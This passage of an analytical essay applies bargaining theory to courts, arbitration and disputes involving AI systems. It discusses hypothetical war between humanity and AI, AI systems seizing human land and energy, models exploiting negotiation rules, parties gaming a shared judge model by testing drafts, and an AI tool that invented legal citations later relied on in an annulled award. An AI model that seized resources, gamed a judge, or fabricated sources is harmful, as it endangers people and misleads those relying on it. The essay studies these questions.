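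A mediator avoids this problem. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the mediator sometimes hides that one side is unarmed, so unarmed sides do better than in open talks. Armed sides get only what they would expect from fighting. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no institution can reduce arming further in this model without its own information or outside money.

The last row adds an adjudicator that can measure strength directly, which Meirowitz and colleagues don't consider. It awards an armed side 80 against an unarmed one and gives equals 50 each. A side then gains 30 by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm. The adjudicator prevents every war but leaves the two sides with less than if they had never talked. It could weaken the incentive to arm by awarding an armed side only 64 against an unarmed one, just enough to prevent a war. A side would then gain 14 by arming, so it would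 still arm if that used up 9, but not if it used up 20.

The more accurately forecast-based awards reward strength, the more reason both sides have to build it. This is a serious problem, and letting each side see the other's arms would not necessarily solve it. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) finds that when the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, war remains possible in every period.

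### Courts between states

States use courts that can't force them to obey. Meirowitz and colleagues cite a count of more than 30 territorial disputes that went to international adjudication after the First World War. They report that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) brought 427 disputes there between 1995 and 2011. The WTO relies on its members to enforce its rulings, for example by raising tariffs against a country that ignores one.

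Mitchell and Hensel, in *International institutions and compliance with agreements*, studied disputes between states. States were more likely to honour agreements reached with the help of an international institution than those reached with the help of another third party, especially if the institution's decision was binding. This suggests that a binding ruling can make compliance more likely even without a police force to enforce it.

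But states choose which disputes to send to court. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013), they are unlikely to join institutions that require things "they have no intention of doing". The legal scholar Guzman writes that states also often leave dispute-resolution clauses out of treaties, although this makes their promises less credible. High compliance may therefore show only that states avoid courts they would disobey. In the coin-flip experiment, acceptance was also highest among the few pairs who had paid to take part.

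*Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* finds that governments in territorial disputes tend to commit to arbitration when domestic politics prevents them from negotiating concessions. Such a government may already want to give up some land and need a court to take the blame. According to the study, compliance depends on how the value of the lost territory compares with the damage that defiance would do to the government's reputation at home and abroad. Countries that trade heavily with each other are also more willing to use the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. These countries have more to lose from a fight, so they might have settled peacefully without the court.

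Born (2012) argues that international tribunals can issue enforceable decisions, contrary to the common view. In commercial arbitration, national courts in most countries will seize a losing company's assets if it doesn't pay. Those assets work much like a deposit because someone else can take them, but enforcement still depends on states.

Gilligan, Johns and Rosendorff (2010) show in *Strengthening International Courts and the Early Settlement of Disputes* that strengthening courts to address weak enforcement could make bargaining harder. In their model, states have private information about the quality of their legal claims, and stronger courts lead them to reveal less of it before a hearing and to settle fewer disputes early. Stronger courts also encourage brinkmanship over valuable assets, which can end in conflict if the court declines to intervene.

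The screening example with chances between 30% and 70% shows why settlement can become rarer. Suppose the two sides split the prize equally if nobody enforces the ruling.

| Chance that someone enforces the ruling | Range of expected results | Disputes that reach court |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 to 60 | 0% |
| 75% | 35 to 65 | 33% |
| 100% | 30 to 70 | 50% |

When enforcement is unlikely, private information about the strength of a legal claim matters little, so the parties settle. Stronger enforcement makes that information more valuable. Stronger enforcement of a forecast-based award would have the same effect if the forecast depended on facts that only one side knew.

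The history of trade disputes is consistent with this. Complaints under the WTO averaged about 34 a year from 1995 to 2000, roughly double the average under the agreement it replaced, which had a weaker court. But the WTO's rules also covered more kinds of trade, which gave its members more to dispute. In *Strengthening International Courts*, Johns compares the two trade systems and the International Court of Justice through case studies and finds that stronger courts have mixed effects on cooperation.

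### What would show that awards can hold

The most convincing evidence would come from losers who complied even though they could have fought and had not chosen the court. Researchers would need to forecast the outcome of a fight before the ruling. If losers comply because defiance wouldn't benefit them, compliance should fall sharply once an award leaves them with less than they expect from fighting. It should also fall when the balance of power shifts and an award no longer matches it. If they comply to protect their reputations, compliance should depend more on who is watching and how often the parties expect to meet again.

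A laboratory experiment could separate these explanations by extending the coin-flip game. Researchers could impose awards at random, some close to the contest's expected result and some far from it, and vary whether players keep the same partner. Other groups could post deposits, or receive awards that improve the winner's odds in the next round. The hardest test would combine a new partner each round, no deposits, and an award that strengthens the winner. If most losers still complied, awards would depend much less on an enforcer than Powell's argument implies.

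## AI systems as parties and as judges

Nearly all the evidence comes from disputes between people, companies or states. AI systems could be harder to bargain with, because outsiders can't easily measure their strength or tell what they intend, and new training can change both within months. AI systems may also be able to prove to an opponent that they have bound themselves to a demand, which people can rarely do.

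### Opponents whose strength is hard to measure

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have different goals and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and fighting would cost it 1, it would accept no less than 98, so its opponents could keep at most 2.

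Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about their chances of winning a war against each other. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the systems' inner workings are hard to interpret. Such a war would also be new, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a bargain, because two sides that are equally unsure of an AI system's strength may still agree on the odds.

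Two AI systems with similar training might disagree less than an AI system and a government would, because they would probably read the evidence similarly. They might also make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes do not prevent a settlement.

Rapid improvement creates a commitment problem. Suppose an AI system has a 40% chance of beating its human opponents today, and an upgrade will soon raise that to 70%. After the upgrade the system will accept no less than 60, so the opponents can keep at most 40, which is less than the 50 they expect from fighting now. A court can't solve this by transferring the prize in stages, because the shift in power comes from new training, not from the award. Updating the award to match each new forecast wouldn't help either, since the opponents' share would fall to 30.

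Goldstein's remedy is to cap increases in capability. If the cap limited the upgrade to 15 points, the system would accept 45 and the opponents could keep as much as 55, so peace would be possible, but someone would have to enforce the cap.

Goldstein also argues that wars stay limited only if both sides can find obvious stopping points, such as sparing cities or halting at a border. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so Goldstein suggests giving them territory. This problem seems less serious between two AI systems, because both may depend on the same kinds of data centres. A court's ruling could also provide a stopping point, because it sets one division of what is in dispute, and each side can expect the other to notice it.

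### Letting AI systems make contracts and sue

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that, without these rights, humans and AI systems would each have reason to attack first, even though both would prefer peace. Neither could trust the other to keep one large treaty. Small trades are safer, because cheating on one gains little and puts later trades at risk. Suppose trade is worth 2 a month to an AI system, and an attack would bring it a one-time gain of 30. The system does better by trading if it expects the relationship to last more than 15 months.

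The main objection is that owning property could make AI systems powerful enough to stop needing the bargain. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party better at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. This shows that an AI system does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it does better by trading than by seizing their land and energy. That depends on how much the system would lose in a fight.

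I think the proposal is more convincing for disputes between two AI systems that human governments can still control. A court can seize property from a system that owns it, and a system that can sue has an alternative to force. But the systems would have to believe that human courts would enforce judgments in their favour, including against people.

### Committing to a demand before the talks

Legal rights would not help if both sides had already bound themselves to refuse any compromise. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides a dispute between two AI systems into two phases. In the first, each system can commit to limits on how it will bargain. In the second, the systems state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the disputed resource. Otherwise, each carries out its stated response, which may mean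 starting a conflict. DiGiovanni's examples of what they might bargain over include legal settlements and computing capacity.

Commitments can be conditional. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if it and its opponent disagree.

To see how early commitments could cause a war, suppose A and B have the same odds and costs as in the running example, so a war would leave A with 50 and B with 30. Each can either compromise or lock in a demand that leaves the other just 2 better off than a war would.

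| | B locks in a high demand | B compromises |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in a high demand | War: A 50, B 30 | A 68, B 32 |
| A compromises | A 52, B 48 | A 60, B 40 |

If A thinks there is an even chance that B will compromise, A expects 59 from a high demand and 56 from compromising. If B thinks the same about A, B expects 39 and 36. Both therefore commit to high demands and fight, although they agree about each side's odds of winning and the losses from war. Each overestimates the chance that the other will compromise, and a better forecast of the war would not correct that.

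Many bargaining models rule out this kind of error by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. In two equilibria of this example, one side demands a lot and the other gives in, so they don't fight. In a third, each side makes a high demand 80% of the time and they fight 64% of the time. DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. This seems right for systems with little experience of each other.

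If a court stepped in after both systems had committed, it could do no better than a negotiator. It could award A 60 and B 40, which would be better for both than war, but A would be bound to refuse anything below 68 and B anything below 48. If A alone had committed, the court could prevent a war by awarding A 68, but this would reward the tactic and encourage others to use it.

A system may also avoid learning what its rival has committed to. A's high demand can influence B only if B learns of it, so B might cut off communication until it can make its own commitment. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because A may do the same. Each could then commit to a demand without knowing the other's.

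The systems would therefore need to commit to the court before committing to any demand. DiGiovanni also suggests software that separates a system's first demand from a conditional rule for renegotiating. For example, both systems could agree to accept the court's award if their demands were incompatible.

Such a rule would prevent the war but encourage high demands. If the court costs each side 2, A gets 58 when both make high demands and the court decides, but 52 when only B makes a high demand. A high demand is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so every dispute reaches the court. Raising the cost above 8 each would restore a reason to compromise, but it would use up most of what the parties save by avoiding war.

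DiGiovanni's model is theoretical and assumes that every commitment is credible and no information is private. DiGiovanni doesn't expect relaxing these assumptions to change which remedies for conflict are most promising. I doubt this holds for courts. If one system knows it is strong and the others don't, it may reject an award that looks fair to everyone else, even if it has made no commitments.

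### How language models bargain today

Companies already use AI to negotiate. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites Walmart's chatbots, which discuss prices and terms with suppliers, and an agent that haggles on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people divided 100 points with either another person or an agent based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Each participant played ten rounds.

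In each round, the first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counter-offer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, neither got anything. Each refusal reduced the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

Players who cared only about money would agree at once on 84 points for the first player and 16 for the second. If the game reached the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to them. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which would also be worth 36 to the first player after one reduction. The second player would keep 40 points, worth 16 to them, so the first player can end the game immediately by offering 16.

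Fu and colleagues found that pairs of people did not reach agreement significantly sooner than people paired with an AI agent. People offered more to other people than to the agent, but were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either. In a third group, where the agent's earnings could affect another participant's payment, people accepted unfair offers from the agent more often and reached agreement significantly sooner, although they didn't offer it significantly more.

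Everyone knew how many points there were and what they would lose through delay, so disagreement about the stakes can't explain the refusals. The results fit Loewenstein and colleagues' suggestion that people bargain partly over fairness. Private information may still have contributed, because nobody knew the lowest offer the other side would accept.

Some earlier experiments disagree with these results. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Borthakur and others found that people rejected unfavourable offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans. In a 2022 study by Erlei and others, many people chose to face a human opponent even when it cost them money. An AI agent negotiating a settlement might therefore do better by making clear which person or company it represents.

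In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, language models bargaining with each other missed deals partly for the reason Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. They also accepted some deals that left them worse off, which none of the theories of settlement would predict.

Other studies in Fu and colleagues' review found behaviour that the theories don't explain. Bianchi and others reported in 2024 that language models could negotiate over many turns but often did so irrationally. Affonso compared 25 models in 2026 and found large differences between model families. Sinha and others found in the same year that translating the instructions changed the models' first offers and how they divided the gains. Neither hidden strength nor a consistent bias towards its own side explains why a model would ask for more in one language than in another. A user could check for this by running the same negotiation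 in several languages before accepting a failure to agree.

Models can also exploit the rules of a negotiation. Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with AI suppliers over price and quantity. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices.

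None of these experiments included a trial with an uncertain result and legal costs, so they can't show which explanation of trials applies best to AI systems. Researchers could test this by repeating the motorcycle-accident experiment with language models, again varying when each one learns its side, and giving one model in some pairs a document that the other lacks. If hidden evidence causes most failures to settle, those pairs should settle less often. If the models fail to settle about equally often in every group, errors or poor bargaining would be a more likely explanation.

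### AI as the arbitrator

An arbitrator is a private judge chosen by the parties, whose decision courts will usually enforce. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched the AI Arbitrator, a system that drafts decisions for human arbitrators. It initially handled only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) explains that the system's developers trained it on past construction awards (more than 1,500, according to Mondaq) and refined it using examples labelled by experts.

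The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system that summarises each side's claims and evidence and has the parties check the summaries. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The parties see only the final award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that many lawyers were excited about the system but reluctant to be the first to use it.

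The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time to decision. It was already quoting these figures by May 2026, so they can be based on very few completed cases. It has also said that the system cuts the time for a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of at least 40%. The two claims may refer to different comparisons, but neither is good evidence of how the system performs in practice.

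Experiments with invented cases offer some evidence of how AI judges differ from human ones. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a fictional war-crimes appeal that American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the ruling under appeal. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the opposite was true of the judges. A judge that follows precedent closely should be easier to predict, which would help parties settle. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may decide differently. The judge in a first conflict between AI systems would also have no precedents to follow.

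### When courts reject an AI's reasoning

An AI arbitrator can replace a fight only if something makes the loser comply. In commercial disputes, this is usually a court willing to enforce the award. In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on sources that an AI tool had invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported decision of its kind.

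Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes an arbitration in which a care provider and the association representing it claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from the public health authority. Their contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and they gave it nearly three years late. The arbitrator ruled that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim. None of the cases or legal commentary that the arbitrator cited existed.

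The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own judgment. Because the invented sources were central to the award and the arbitrator had not checked them, the court held that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) adds that the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI, and it accepted that an award could survive minor citation errors.

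An American court might have let the award stand. Under federal law, judges can overturn an award only for a few reasons, such as misconduct or bias, and generally can't review the arbitrator's reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton doubts that one invented citation would justify overturning an award. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American case to raise the issue, the plaintiff alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the issue.

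Lawmakers and courts have since limited what AI may decide. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes a law, effective January 1, 2027, that forbids arbitrators in California from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to the California State Assembly, and Daily Journal predicted that an earlier draft would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. The law's effect may depend on whether courts count drafting an award as part of the decision. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that the province's courts adopted guidelines that let judges use AI for some supporting tasks but not to assess evidence or deliberate.

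The Quebec court's argument about consent is weaker if both sides knowingly choose an AI judge. Two companies whose AI agents disagree might prefer one. But if courts refuse to enforce its decisions, the winner will have to rely on deposits, reputation or some other penalty.

### A judge built on the same model as a party

The American Arbitration Association built its AI Arbitrator on OpenAI's models, according to an excerpt from The Verge in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Many AI agents also run on OpenAI's models, so a judge of this kind could run on the same model as one of the parties.

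The party could then test its arguments on its own copy of the judge model before submitting them. Suppose the judge's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning varies between drafts of the same argument with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A plaintiff that tests 100 drafts and submits the best can expect an estimate about 25 points above the average. If the average is 60%, the plaintiff expects to win 85% of the time and wants at least 75. A defendant that doesn't know about the testing will pay at most 70. The plaintiff's access to the model therefore prevents a settlement, just as the secret weapon did in Fearon's example.

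If both sides can test their arguments equally well, neither gains much advantage over the other. Both can also predict the decision, which should help them settle. The association already offers a tool for such testing, the Resolution Simulator. Dechert reports that it produces simulated decisions using the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. But the simulator works from one party's submission, so each side could get an encouraging result from its own version of the facts. If both believed their results, they could become less likely to settle.

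Sharing a model with a party could also bias the judge, even if the party does no testing. The judge might be more easily persuaded by arguments that resemble its own reasoning, or miss the same mistakes the party misses. Its developer might have a financial interest in one side winning. We would not let a human arbitrator's employer supply one side's lawyer, and I see no reason to be less strict with an AI judge.

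The parties could reduce these risks by selecting the judge at random from several developers' models after both have submitted their arguments. They could also have a neutral system rewrite both submissions in the same style, then check whether the decision changes. Neither method would remove errors common to every leading model. A human arbitrator who examines the evidence before reading the AI's draft might catch some of those errors, but would make the process slower and more expensive.

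### What people have tried so far

Commercial AI agents do not appear to have a working tribunal of their own. When one agent makes a bad deal with another, the dispute is between the people or companies they represent, who use ordinary courts, arbitrators or refund procedures. A dedicated tribunal could be useful for disputes too small to justify an hour of a human arbitrator's time, but it would have to decide them without human review, which courts may not accept.

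| Part of the proposal | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents that negotiate for companies | In commercial use |
| Forecasts given to both sides of a dispute | Tried in a Mexican court with people as the parties |
| AI drafts an award and a human decides | Available for some construction disputes, with no award by March 2026 |
| AI decides alone and courts enforce the result | No established practice, and American courts might refuse |
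| AI systems own property and sue in their own names | A proposal |
| AI systems make conditional commitments that rivals can check | Theory only |
| A court divides a prize between AI systems according to the forecast result of a fight | Theory only |
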